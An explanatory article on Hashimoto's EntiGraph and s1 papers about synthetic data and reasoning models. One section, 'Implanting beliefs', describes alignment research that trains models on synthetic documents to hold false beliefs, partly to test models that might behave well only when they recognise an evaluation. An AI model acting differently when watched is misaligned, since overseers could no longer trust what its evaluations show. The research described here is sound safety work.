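# Tatsunori Hashimoto's work on synthetic data and test-time scaling: EntiGraph and s1

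## Who Hashimoto is and what the two papers set out to do

Tatsunori Hashimoto is an assistant professor of computer science at Stanford University who studies language models, the systems that produce text in chatbots such as ChatGPT. He is the last author of two papers about getting more out of little data. In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) asked how a model can learn the contents of a few documents. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked how little it takes to turn an ordinary model into one that reasons at length before it answers.

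Hashimoto earned his PhD at MIT under Tommi Jaakkola and David Gifford and belongs to Stanford's statistical machine learning and natural language processing groups. His group's research subjects include instruction-following models, benchmarks for safety and capabilities, and membership inference (working out whether a given text was in a model's training data), according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's short biography, *Tatsunori B. Hashimoto*. On his Stanford HAI profile page, *Tatsunori Hashimoto*, he says he uses statistical tools to make machine learning systems "more robust and trustworthy". In spring 2026 he and Percy Liang, a co-author of s1, taught Stanford CS336, a course on building language models from scratch.

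### How a language model learns and answers

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, a model might split "unhelpful" into "un" and "helpful". A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. A straight line, y = ax + b, has two parameters, a and b. Llama 3 8B, the Meta model that Yang and colleagues trained further, has about eight billion parameters.

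Developers set most of these numbers through pretraining, in which the model learns to predict each token in an enormous body of text from the ones before it. The penalty for each prediction is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the text reads "The capital of France is Paris" and the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.25, the penalty is about 1.39. A small change to the parameters that raises the probability to 0.5 lowers the penalty to about 0.69. Training consists of a very large number of such changes.

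Continued pretraining applies the same procedure to a finished model, with new text. A hospital might take a general model and train it further on medical papers. Supervised fine-tuning uses pairs of questions and answers instead of running text. A developer might pair "What is the French for 'good morning'?" with "Bonjour" and train the model to produce that answer when given the question. If another model, usually a stronger one, writes the answers, the procedure is called distillation. For example, a developer might send ten thousand questions to a commercial chatbot, save the replies and train a smaller model on them.

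A reasoning trace is the working that a model writes out before its final answer. Asked for 17 × 24, a model might write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68 before answering 408. The model runs once for every token it produces, so a trace of 2,000 tokens takes roughly ten times the computation of a trace of 200. Researchers call the computation used for answering test-time compute, to distinguish it from the computation used for training. Test-time scaling means using more test-time compute to raise accuracy, for example by having the model write longer traces, or by having it answer the same question 64 times and keeping the most common answer.

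### Alpaca

Hashimoto had worked on cheap distillation before either paper. In March 2023, *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023), with Hashimoto again listed last, presented a small model that imitated text-davinci-003, a commercial model from OpenAI. The group saw two obstacles to doing this at a university, getting a strong pretrained model and getting good examples of instructions with answers. Meta had just removed the first by releasing its LLaMA models to researchers. For the second, the group started with 175 human-written examples and prompted text-davinci-003 to produce more in the same style, which gave them 52,000 for less than $500. Fine-tuning the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA on these examples took three hours on eight graphics chips and cost less than $100.

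Alpaca's five student authors then compared the two models' answers without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89, though Taori and colleagues conceded that the evaluation might be limited in scale and diversity. They also found that Alpaca often made things up, even compared with text-davinci-003. For example, it wrongly named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania. Alpaca had clearly picked up text-davinci-003's style, including its short answers.

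Taori and colleagues gave three reasons for restricting Alpaca to academic research, one of which was that OpenAI's terms of use barred customers from building competing models with its outputs. They also considered whether to publish the recipe at all, since both people who would misuse the capability and people who might prepare defences would learn that it was within reach. They judged that the benefit to research outweighed the danger. They later took the public demonstration offline, citing hosting costs and the weakness of their content filters.

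Both later papers also rely on a stronger model's output. Yang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo write new text about their source documents. The s1 method is closer to Alpaca's, but its answers include reasoning traces and it uses about a fiftieth as many examples.

### Learning from a few documents

Pretraining uses data inefficiently. A 13-year-old has learned from fewer than 100 million tokens of language, Yang and colleagues noted, while the best open models of 2024 had trained on 15 trillion, at least 150,000 times as many. Models need so much data partly because they must train on a fact hundreds or thousands of times, in varied wording, before they can use it reliably. Even then, a model trained on "A is B" often cannot complete "B is A", a failure researchers call the reversal curse.

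This matters a great deal for a company's internal files or a narrow scientific specialty, where a fact may appear only once, and little for facts repeated across the internet. Yang and colleagues expected such specialized material to grow in importance because large models already contain most common knowledge and their developers are using up the supply of public text.

They give the example of a new area of mathematics covered only in a handful of textbooks. A model that trains directly on those books will probably learn little. Linear algebra's textbooks are no better, but the subject is easier to learn because the internet also has lecture notes, arguments on question-and-answer sites and working code for the same ideas. The paper therefore proposes using a language model to turn the small collection into a large and varied one, then continuing pretraining on the result. EntiGraph is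 their method for generating the larger collection.

Earlier continued pretraining to adapt models to medicine, law, mathematics or computer code used between about 15 billion and 620 billion tokens. Yang and colleagues started with 1.3 million, roughly 10,000 times fewer than the smallest of those collections.

The most common alternative for giving a model access to documents is retrieval, in which software finds relevant passages and adds them to the model's input with each question. Retrieval leaves the knowledge outside the model, though, and can supply only as much text as the model can take in at once. Researchers can also edit single facts in a model's parameters, but this does not scale to whole collections. Yang and colleagues wanted the knowledge in the parameters, so in their main test the model answered questions about the documents without access to them. Training gave the model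 most of the benefit that access to the documents would have given it.

### Reproducing o1

The second paper, s1, came out of a race to copy OpenAI's o1, a model that writes a long reasoning trace before it answers. OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024, the same month the EntiGraph paper appeared. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gave results on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students. GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier model, solved 12% of the problems on average, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem. The figure rose to 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers, and to 93% when a separately trained scoring function chose among 1,000. A weaker early version, o1-preview, which went on sale the day o1 was announced, scored 44.6% and was later the model s1 was compared against.

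Two charts in the announcement attracted particular attention. They showed o1's accuracy on the AIME rising steadily, one as OpenAI used more compute for training and the other as the model used more for answering. OpenAI attributed this ability to large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things and a reward strengthens whatever worked, but it kept the method secret. It also hid the raw reasoning traces, which a rival would need for distillation, and showed users a summary written by the model. Its stated reasons included competitive advantage, user experience and the wish to monitor unaltered reasoning.

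Other groups tried to reproduce o1, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published the most important result on 20 January 2025. DeepSeek (2025) reported that its model R1 performed on a par with o1. It released R1's parameters under a permissive licence and allowed others to use the model's outputs for fine-tuning and distillation, whereas OpenAI's terms had restricted such use in Alpaca's case. It also released six smaller models that it had distilled from R1.

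DeepSeek published the method as well. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) begins with an experimental version, R1-Zero, that learned to reason without any worked examples. The model produced 16 answers to each question. Simple rules checked whether each final answer was correct and in the right format, and no one graded the reasoning. The training procedure then scored each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's own reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If four of the 16 answers are correct and all 16 are in the right format, each correct answer scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes correct answers more likely and wrong ones less likely.

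Over 10,400 steps of this training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning traces grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and at one point the model suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often as it stopped to recheck its work. The final R1 needed further training stages, partly because R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese.

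Each of those steps used 512 sampled answers, so the run used more than five million in total. Few universities could afford that. Muennighoff and colleagues released s1 at the end of January, days after R1. They were looking for the simplest method that would produce strong reasoning and test-time scaling. DeepSeek had already shown that one model's reasoning could be distilled into another, and other teams were doing this with tens of thousands of examples. s1 was new in using only 1,000 examples and a crude way of controlling how long the model reasons. The resulting model beat o1-preview on competition mathematics.

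### Who did the work

Zitong Yang, a doctoral student in statistics, and Neil Band, a doctoral student in computer science, led the EntiGraph paper and contributed equally to it. Their co-authors were Shuangping Li, Hashimoto and the statistician Emmanuel Candès. They presented it at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) as an oral, a talk slot given to a small share of accepted papers.

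The s1 paper has ten authors, and four of them share first place: Niklas Muennighoff, Yang, Weijia Shi and Xiang Lisa Li. Its opening footnote lists who did what. Yang and Muennighoff started the project and built the method for controlling the length of the reasoning. They collected the questions with Shi and built the data pipeline with Xiang Lisa Li. Shi and Luke Zettlemoyer came up with the idea of using only 1,000 examples. The paper appeared at an ICLR workshop and then, also as an oral, at the Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing (EMNLP) conference in Suzhou in November 2025.

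Hashimoto is listed last on both papers, a place that in computer science usually goes to a senior researcher who supervised the work. Each paper's authors make its claims jointly. Muennighoff was the guest on *Inside s1*, the TWIML podcast's episode about the second paper.

Yang's doctoral thesis, *Continually Self-Improving AI* (March 2026), which Candès and Hashimoto co-advised, connects the two lines of work. Yang recalls that EntiGraph's success left a doubt. GPT-4, which wrote the synthetic text, was far more capable than the model trained on it, so the gain might have been "genuine learning, or merely distillation from a stronger teacher". From the s1 result, Yang reasons that a model cannot learn mathematics from 1,000 questions, so the ability must already have been there after pretraining. Fine-tuning only brought it out, which researchers call elicitation. The s1 paper had offered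 this as a hypothesis, and the thesis states it more confidently. Both results led Yang to the next project, in which a model improves its own pretraining with synthetic text, without help from a stronger model.

### What Hashimoto has said

Hashimoto's own statements are mostly about data. In the abstract of *Back to the Future*, a talk at Harvard in October 2025, Hashimoto (2025) argued that compute has become so abundant that data is starting to be the bottleneck, and that the ability to trade one for the other may be crucial. In the slides, *Back to the future*, Hashimoto presents EntiGraph as an answer to the challenge of "learning from 10,000x less data". Hashimoto also says there that, to a surprising extent, naive methods with the right data can unlock even long reasoning, which fits s1 closely.

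In his slides, Hashimoto also criticizes the field. He calls open research on synthetic data "messy" because so much of it involves distilling larger models or drawing out abilities that a model already has. Both criticisms are relevant to the two papers, and he then asks whether the EntiGraph idea can work without a ready-made teacher.

Cost is another recurring theme. At a workshop, Hashimoto (2025) asked in *Data-centric LM research on an academic budget* whether academics can do serious research on training data without a large budget. In a May 2026 talk, *New directions in synthetic data*, Hashimoto (2026) described synthetic data so far as an "effective, if boring set of techniques" and proposed engineering and optimising data from end to end, much as researchers already do with algorithms.

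## Teaching a model a small set of documents: EntiGraph

Yang and colleagues tried the obvious way to teach Llama 3 8B a set of 265 articles and short books, which was to continue its pretraining on them. The model became slightly worse at answering questions about the texts. Its accuracy fell from 39.49% to 38.15%, even though the group had tuned the number of passes over the texts and the share of ordinary text mixed in. They suggest that heavy training on a narrow collection may damage the model's general command of English. Another possible reason they give is that the texts state most facts in only one way, which gives the model too little variety and leaves it open to the reversal curse.

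Paraphrasing the texts helps a little. The group had GPT-4 Turbo reword each article repeatedly, in language for a toddler, in the style of Wikipedia and in an erudite scholar's vocabulary. Accuracy improved so slowly that they stopped at 38 million tokens. A paraphrase follows the article's order and emphasis, so if the article mentions two things pages apart, the paraphrase does too, and no sentence connects them. Repeated wording probably didn't cause the slow improvement, since only 0.5% of the eight-token sequences in the paraphrases also occurred in the originals.

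### The procedure

EntiGraph works on one document at a time. It first prompts a language model for a short summary and a list of the document's entities, meaning its important people, places, objects and concepts. One of the 265 texts is "Defining Decay Down", David Plotz's article about American dentistry, whose entities include checkups, fluoride and enamel.

The next prompt contains the whole article again, along with two entities from the list. Given fluoride and enamel, GPT-4 Turbo retells the article once with emphasis on fluoride and once with emphasis on enamel, then discusses how the two interact in the article. EntiGraph repeats this for every pair on the list and for some groups of three. Keeping the article in the prompt encourages the model to describe relations that the text supports, rather than its own associations with the two words.

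A list of n entities gives n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triplets. For 30 entities, that makes 435 pairs and 4,060 triplets, so a single article of about 5,000 tokens can supply thousands of different writing tasks. These combinations give EntiGraph's output the variety that repeated paraphrasing leaves to chance. EntiGraph turned 1.3 million tokens of source text into 455 million tokens of synthetic text, about 350 times as many.

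Yang and colleagues then continued pretraining Llama 3 8B on this text, going through it twice. Training on new material can make a model forget what it knew, so each batch had a 10% chance of coming from ordinary web and book text instead. Eight Nvidia H100 data-centre chips processed 6,090 tokens a second, so the two passes over 455 million tokens took about 41 hours.

### What the model learned

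The 265 texts come from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension benchmark made up largely of science fiction and journalism. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. Many questions assume that the reader has the text at hand ("What does the author think about..."), so the group added the title and author to each one, which gave 4,609 questions that make sense on their own. GPT-4 answered 51.30% of them correctly without the texts and 86.09% when given the right article, which suggests that it had not learned much of this material beforehand.

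| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 39.49% |
| Llama 3 8B trained on the raw texts | 38.15% |
| Llama 3 8B trained on EntiGraph text | 56.22% |
| Llama 3 8B with retrieval | 60.35% |
| Llama 3 8B trained on EntiGraph text, with retrieval | 62.60% |
| GPT-4 without the texts | 51.30% |
| GPT-4 given the right article | 86.09% |

After training on the EntiGraph text, the small model beat GPT-4 on questions about texts that neither could consult while answering. When the group trained the model on random portions of the 455 million synthetic tokens, each doubling in the amount of text added roughly the same number of points to its accuracy.

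The paper compares EntiGraph with a strong retrieval system, which found the right article for 99.63% of the questions. Retrieval raised the untrained model's accuracy by 60.35 − 39.49 = 20.86 points, and EntiGraph raised it by 56.22 − 39.49 = 16.73 points. The paper's claim that EntiGraph gives 80% of the gain from having the documents available comes from the ratio 16.73 / 20.86. The 80% is measured against what an eight-billion-parameter model can do with retrieved passages. GPT-4's accuracy of 86.09% shows that the texts contain answers to many more of the questions.

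Yang and colleagues call training and retrieval complementary, which is true, but EntiGraph adds only 2.25 points once a system has retrieval. Most of what the training teaches is therefore information the search would have found anyway. The stronger argument for training is that it could save money. A company whose staff ask thousands of questions about the same files could pay once to train the model, instead of paying to process long passages with every question.

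The model could also use this knowledge outside multiple-choice tests. The group trained it further to follow instructions, then asked it to summarize articles given only their titles and authors. GPT-4 split each summary into claims and checked them against the article. When asked for longer summaries, the EntiGraph model added more of the article's important points and only a few more false claims, while a model trained on the raw texts added mostly false claims.

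### Why rearranging the facts helps

Yang and colleagues built a simplified mathematical model to explain how EntiGraph can help even though it is not supposed to add any facts to the source. The model treats a document as a set of ordered pairs of entities whose relation the document states. It also assumes that a language model memorizes every pair it trains on and infers no others.

Suppose a document relates A to B in one paragraph and B to C in another. A model trained on the document learns two of the six ordered pairs of entities, so its accuracy is one third. In each round, EntiGraph picks one of the six pairs at random. If it picks (A, C), the generator follows the chain through B and writes text relating A to C. Training on that text teaches the model a third pair. No chain leads from B to A, C to B, or C to A, so the model can't learn those pairs and its accuracy can never exceed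 one half.

The chance that EntiGraph has picked A–C at least once in t rounds is 1 − (5/6)^t, which is 17% after one round, 52% after four and 84% after ten. Expected accuracy after t rounds is therefore 1/3 + 1/6 × (1 − (5/6)^t). The general formula has the same form:

Acc(M_t) ~ p + C(1 − Σ μ(k)(1 − a_k)^t)

Here M_t is the table of pairs the model knows after t rounds, and Acc(M_t) is the share of all pairs in that table. A share p of the pairs appears directly in the source, and a further share C is reachable through chains of stated relations. a_k is the chance that one round supplies a particular pair, and μ(k) is the fraction of reachable pairs with that chance. The chances differ because an explanation of a long chain also covers the entities along the way. If a document relates A to B, B to C and C to D, EntiGraph can supply A–C by picking either A–C or A–D, but A–D only by picking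 A–D.

Accuracy then grows in three phases. At first most reachable pairs are missing from the table and growth is roughly linear. Later the easy pairs are already there and the rest turn up rarely, so growth becomes log-linear, meaning that each doubling of the text adds about the same amount of accuracy. Finally the reachable pairs run out and accuracy levels off. The theory explains why the gains should slow and eventually stop, but it does not independently predict the log-linear phase. The proof is also consistent with many other slowing curves, and the group chose the logarithm partly because it matched their experiments.

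A version of the formula fitted to the measured accuracies plateaus at about 64.5%, higher than retrieval achieved. The fitted curve comes within one point of that plateau at about 2.4 billion synthetic tokens, five times as many as the group generated. This extrapolation is rough because the curve has seven adjustable parameters and no run went beyond 455 million tokens.

### Distillation, accuracy and transfer

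To test whether Llama was just picking up GPT-4 Turbo's abilities, the group repeated the procedure but generated the text with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model about as capable as the one being trained. This produced 334 million tokens. Accuracy was lower than before but rose at the same rate per doubling, and it still passed GPT-4's 51.30%.

This is good evidence that EntiGraph does not need a stronger teacher. The lower level also suggests that a better writer helps. Even the weaker writer had extensive instruction training, however. In his thesis, Yang treats the question as open and says the group deliberately allowed distillation because they were studying data efficiency.

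A generator can also invent things, so the group hand-labelled 150 random sentences from the synthetic text. About 53% were subjective, such as interpretations of a character or theme, and the source supported 94% of the rest. This is reassuring, but the check covered only about 70 factual sentences, and the group did the labelling itself. It also warns that the articles were easy for GPT-4 Turbo, which might fabricate more when writing about harder material, such as a complex research paper.

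They also tested EntiGraph on harder material, using 124,000 tokens of transcripts from 15 Coursera lectures on technical subjects such as machine learning. Some of the exam questions had several correct answers. With up to 32 million synthetic tokens, EntiGraph raised accuracy from 48.26% to 53.87%. The method therefore transfers, although the 5.6-point gain is about a third of the gain on QuALITY and came from far less synthetic text.

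### Later methods

In *SPA*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined whether the graph of entities is necessary by replacing it with seven fixed prompts based on research into how people study. The prompts produce key concepts, a mind map, implications, probing questions with answers, case studies, a discussion between two readers and a teacher's explanation. On the QuALITY texts, with 455 million tokens for each method, SPA scored 57.03% and EntiGraph scored 56.22%.

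That difference is about 37 questions out of 4,609, small enough to call the two methods level on this test. The difference in price is more important. Tang and colleagues used an open model, gpt-oss-120b, which costs about a fiftieth as much as GPT-4 Turbo and produced worse training data than it in a direct comparison. They also tested both methods with the same generator on 609 articles, using questions that require facts from several articles. Their prompts beat EntiGraph by 1.2 points when they trained a Qwen model and by 4.1 points when they trained Llama 3 8B. Variety in the synthetic data seems to matter more than the particular method used to produce it.

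In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues at Meta (2025) let the model propose its own ways of studying each document, such as putting events on a timeline. They tested this on obscure questions about Wikipedia articles. Training on the articles themselves gave 16% accuracy, paraphrases 26%, synthetic questions and answers 48%, and their method 66%. Accuracy stopped improving as they added more paraphrases or synthetic questions, but it kept improving with text from the model's own study strategies, up to four billion words.

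Lin and colleagues left EntiGraph out of their tests because synthetic questions had worked better in the EntiGraph paper's own appendix. This is a weak reason. Questions and answers were more effective per token, and 28 million tokens of them brought accuracy close to what EntiGraph achieved with 455 million. But they cost over $5,000 to generate, since GPT-4 Turbo had to read a whole article each time to produce a little text, and Lin and colleagues found that such data soon stops helping. When Tang and colleagues later ran EntiGraph and Active Reading with the same generator on the 609 articles, EntiGraph was two points ahead with Qwen and almost exactly level with Llama.

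Lin and colleagues also found that the model recalled the original Wikipedia articles less well when they added many more to the training set, a problem that would not appear with a collection of 265 texts. They largely solved it by training with much larger parameter changes and by raising the share of ordinary text far above the 10% that had been enough for EntiGraph.

### Synthetic text without a stronger teacher

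Yang's next project, a collaboration between Apple and Stanford, no longer used GPT-4. In *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, which Hashimoto co-authored, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model could write useful pretraining text after learning only from the pretraining collection.

Their method first finds pairs of related documents in the collection, such as a research paper and a program that implements it. They then train the model to write one document of a pair when given the other, and use it to generate new documents from those throughout the collection. No prompt specifies what the new document should be. Given a discussion of coffeehouses in San Diego, for example, the model wrote an essay about espresso machines and beans. Finally, they train a new model from scratch on the real and synthetic text together.

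The team compared this with two alternatives at the same number of training tokens. A baseline model repeated the real text 20 times, and an "oracle" model trained on far more unique text. The synthetic text gave roughly 43% of the oracle's gain in question-answering accuracy for a model with three billion parameters and 58% for one with six billion. The team describes the oracle as having 20 times more unique data, but in the larger runs it had 482 billion unique tokens against the baseline's 50 billion, because the team had no more. They justify this with a smaller experiment in which using text twice worked almost as well as using new text.

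The absolute gains are modest. The six-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose 1.32 points from 58.29%, while the oracle's rose 2.26. About 6.5% of the synthetic documents in that run contained factual errors, compared with 1.8% of real ones. A small outside model helped find the related documents but wrote none of the text. The experiment shows that synthetic text can help without a stronger model to write it. But it concerns general pretraining and does not show how much GPT-4 contributed to EntiGraph's results on a small collection.

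### Implanting beliefs

Alignment researchers use a closely related technique, called synthetic document fine-tuning, to make models treat false statements as true. One purpose is to test how a model behaves when it believes a situation is real, because a model that recognizes a safety evaluation might behave well only during the test. Researchers also use the technique to build models with known flaws and check whether auditors can find them.

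*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examined how deeply a model holds such beliefs. For each false claim, a language model wrote news articles, textbook passages and other documents from an imagined world in which the claim was true. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. One claim was that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. The researchers tested whether the model would use the wrong temperature when writing software for a smart oven, and whether it would defend the claim in a debate with another model.

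Models usually held to plausible falsehoods in these tests, even when the researchers told them that they had just been trained on something false. They more easily abandoned claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law applied that law to physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. Slocum and colleagues also found that varied documents worked better than paraphrases of a single description, much as Yang and colleagues had found for true information.

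The technique normally requires a new training run for each set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, instead trained one model on documents about thousands of false facts, putting the relevant fact in a marked part of the prompt each time. When tested on facts not used in training, the original model relied on the new fact without citing the prompt in 9% of answers. This rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

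The combined model abandoned these beliefs more easily when challenged than models from separate training runs did. But it remained better at telling real things from invented ones, an ability that training on a single false fact had damaged. Sutradhar and Roger also tried the method in early alignment audits, without success. The small model they used often acted as if it believed ordinary prompts already, so the training had little to improve.

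## Building a reasoning model from 1,000 examples

EntiGraph made a small collection of text much larger. For s1, Muennighoff and colleagues instead gathered 59,029 questions and cut them to a training set of 1,000, which they call s1K.

### Choosing the questions

More than half of the questions came from NuminaMATH, a collection of mathematics problems from websites, and most of the rest came from mathematics competitions and science olympiads. The group added two small sets of its own, one of 182 questions from Stanford's probability exams for statistics doctoral students and one of 23 brain-teasers like those trading firms use in job interviews. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking wrote a reasoning trace and an answer for each question. To keep test questions out of the training data, the group removed any question that shared eight consecutive words or tokens with a test question.

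The group first filtered for quality. It dropped questions on which Gemini's interface had returned errors, leaving 54,116, and then those with formatting faults, such as references to missing images, leaving 51,581. It then filtered for difficulty. Two Qwen models, with seven and 32 billion parameters, attempted every question, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet marked their answers. The group removed every question that either model got right, which left 24,496. It was about to train the larger Qwen model, so the training set would consist mostly of problems that model had just failed to solve.

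The last filter was for variety. Claude sorted the questions into fields such as geometry or thermodynamics. A program then picked a field at random, drew one question from it, and repeated this until the set was full. Within a field, the draw favoured questions with long traces, on the assumption that harder problems need more working. The question with the longest trace had about a one-in-two chance of being drawn, the next a one-in-four chance, and so on. The final 1,000 questions cover 50 fields. Geometry has the most questions, with 109, and biology has 41.

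The group took 384 of the 1,000 questions directly from sources it considered reliable instead of drawing them this way: past AIME papers, a science benchmark called GPQA and a competition collection called MATH. It chose only questions that Gemini had answered correctly, and only MATH problems with traces of more than 5,600 tokens. For the other 616 questions, the group accepted wrong answers because it mainly wanted to capture the reasoning process. A grading model judged 53.6% of the answers in s1K correct. If that includes all 384 answers to the directly chosen questions, only about a quarter of the other 616 are correct.

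### Training and scores

The group fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on s1K. Training made five passes through the dataset and took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. In each example, a marker separates the reasoning trace from the answer.

Training on complete examples made the model's outputs shorter and more accurate. When the group limited examples to 4,096 tokens, 74% were cut off before the end. The resulting model wrote about 20,700 tokens per AIME problem and solved 30% of them. With full examples, it wrote about 7,000 tokens per problem and solved 50%. A model apparently does not learn when to stop if it seldom sees a complete trace in training.

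The group tested s1-32B on the 30 problems of AIME24, on 500 problems from MATH, and on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 PhD-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. The table gives the percentage correct.

| Model | AIME24 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1-32B without budget forcing | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| s1-32B with budget forcing | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
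| o1-preview | 44.6 | 85.5 | 73.3 |
| o1 | 74.4 | 94.8 | 77.3 |

The s1-32B model beat o1-preview on both mathematics tests but scored almost 14 points lower on science. The paper's abstract gives the lead in mathematics as "up to 27%", and Muennighoff and colleagues kept that figure in the abstract of the EMNLP version. The 27% is a relative gain on AIME24, where s1-32B scored 12.1 points above o1-preview's 44.6.

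Each AIME24 problem is worth 3.3 points. Fine-tuning took the model from 8 problems to 15, and budget forcing took it from 15 to 17. That two-problem gain is well within the noise. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine reasoning models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. They recommend averaging at least ten runs on tests this small. The s1 group switched random sampling off, but still found that two supposedly identical runs could match for thousands of tokens, differ in one, and end with different answers.

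The gain from fine-tuning is better supported. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested a seven-billion-parameter model trained on the same 1,000 questions, with traces from DeepSeek's R1, and it outscored its starting model on all six of their mathematics tests. AIME24 may still overstate s1-32B's ability. On the 2025 AIME, which came out after the model's release, s1-32B solved 26.7% of the problems without budget forcing, compared with 50.0% on AIME24. R1's score fell less, from 79.8% to 70.0%.

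### Whether the selection mattered

To see whether their filters had helped, Muennighoff and colleagues trained the same model on other selections from the pool.

| Training set | AIME24 | Difference from s1K, 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at random | 36.7 | −27 to −3 points |
| 1,000 spread evenly across fields | 26.7 | −40 to −10 points |
| 1,000 with the longest traces | 33.3 | −37 to 0 points |
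| All 59,000 | 53.3 | −13 to +20 points |
| s1K | 50.0 | |

Careful selection probably helped, but the intervals are too wide to show how much. The test also doesn't show whether the full set is better than s1K. Training on the full set took 394 GPU-hours, while training on s1K took seven. The models' scores were closer on the other tests. On MATH500 all five scored between 90.4% and 93.0%, and on GPQA Diamond the model trained on the longest traces beat the s1K model by two points.

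The paper attributes s1K's lead over the rival sets of 1,000 to its combination of quality, difficulty and variety. The 384 directly chosen questions make up more than a third of s1K and come from the same three sources as the tests, while the rival sets had no such reserved share. None of the test questions is in s1K, but training on the same kinds of problem could also account for part of its lead.

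### Elicitation

Surprisingly, training on 1,000 examples, nearly half of them with wrong answers, almost doubled a model's AIME24 score. Muennighoff and colleagues hypothesize that the training elicited reasoning ability the model already had, since its pretraining data probably contained a great deal of reasoning. They compare this to LIMA, a 2023 project in which 1,000 examples were enough to get a pretrained model to answer the way users prefer.

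Two of the group's results fit this explanation. A trace with a wrong answer teaches mathematics poorly, but it can still show a model how to work at length, check a step and try another approach. If the examples mainly bring out an existing ability, another 58,000 should add little, which is roughly what the group found.

The hypothesis would be doubtful if fine-tuned models could solve problems that the original model never solves, however many attempts it gets. Hochlehnert and colleagues found some evidence of this. On AIME24, their small fine-tuned model led its starting model by 5.7 points when each had one attempt per problem, and by 13.5 points when each had ten. If training had only made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally, the lead should have shrunk with more attempts. But ten attempts are too few to show that the original model would never solve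 these problems. A supporter of the elicitation hypothesis could also argue that the original model's answers were too short for it to use what it knew.

Large gains from much more data would count against the idea that 1,000 examples are enough. In the same evaluation, training on the 1,000 examples raised the seven-billion-parameter model's AIME24 score from 12.3% to 19.0%, while training the same starting model on another team's much larger set raised it to 53.0%. The evidence conflicts at 32 billion parameters. DeepSeek trained a model of that size on 800,000 examples and reported 72.6% on AIME24, but an appendix to the s1 paper lists the same model at 58.3%, close to s1-32B. Muennighoff and colleagues call it an open question whether 1,000 examples could match DeepSeek's result. Elicitation seems to explain much of s1-32B's gain but to work poorly as an explanation for smaller models,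 which may have less ability to bring out.

### Budget forcing

Fine-tuning gave s1-32B the habit of reasoning at length but no way to set the length. Budget forcing does this while the model is answering, and needs no further training:

1. The model writes its reasoning until it produces the marker that ends it or reaches a maximum number of tokens.
2. If it reaches the maximum, the software inserts the marker, sometimes followed by "Final Answer:", and the model gives its best answer so far.
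3. If the model produces the marker too early, the software removes it, adds the word "Wait" and lets the model continue. The software can do this several times.

The paper gives the example of asking the model how many times the letter r occurs in "raspberry". The model went through the word letter by letter, skipped one r in the double r and concluded that there were two. The software replaced the end marker with "Wait". The model then reread the question, spelled the word out again and counted three.

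Muennighoff and colleagues compared budget forcing with other ways of controlling length, using three measures. Each method gets several runs at different lengths, and f(a) is the accuracy of a run that used a tokens:

Control = share of runs whose length stayed within the set limits

Scaling = average of (f(b) − f(a)) / (b − a) over all pairs of runs with b > a

Performance = highest f(a) in any run

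Suppose a method scores 30% with 2,000 tokens, 40% with 4,000 and 50% with 8,000. The slopes between each pair of results are 5, 3.3 and 2.5 percentage points per thousand tokens. The method's scaling is the average of these slopes, 3.6, and its performance is its highest score, 50%.

Budget forcing had 100% control, which is almost guaranteed because the software enforces the limit. It also had a positive slope and the best performance, 56.7%. Stating a token limit in the prompt worked badly, with 40% control and a negative slope, because the model could not reliably count its own tokens. When the group limited the number of steps instead, the model wrote fewer but longer steps, so the total length hardly changed. Asking for short or long thinking gave the steepest slope, but the group measured it with only two runs, and the better one reached just 36.7%.

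Another method was to generate answers until one was short enough. Getting below 3,500 tokens took an average of 655 attempts per problem. Accuracy fell as the group raised the limit. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the model tends to be on the right track from the start in short traces, while long ones tend to contain mistakes and backtracking. Hochlehnert and colleagues later found that longer answers were also less accurate in many models, even among answers that finished well before the length limit. A long trace may therefore be a sign of difficulty, so it is less obvious that lengthening one should help.

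The group extended s1-32B's reasoning two, four and six times. Accuracy on AIME24 reached about 57% and levelled off by the sixth extension. Extending the reasoning too many times could send the model into repetitive loops. With two extensions, adding "Wait" gave 53.3%, while "Hmm", "Alternatively" and no added word each gave 50.0%. The difference is one problem, so there is little evidence that "Wait" works better than the other options.

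### Later tests

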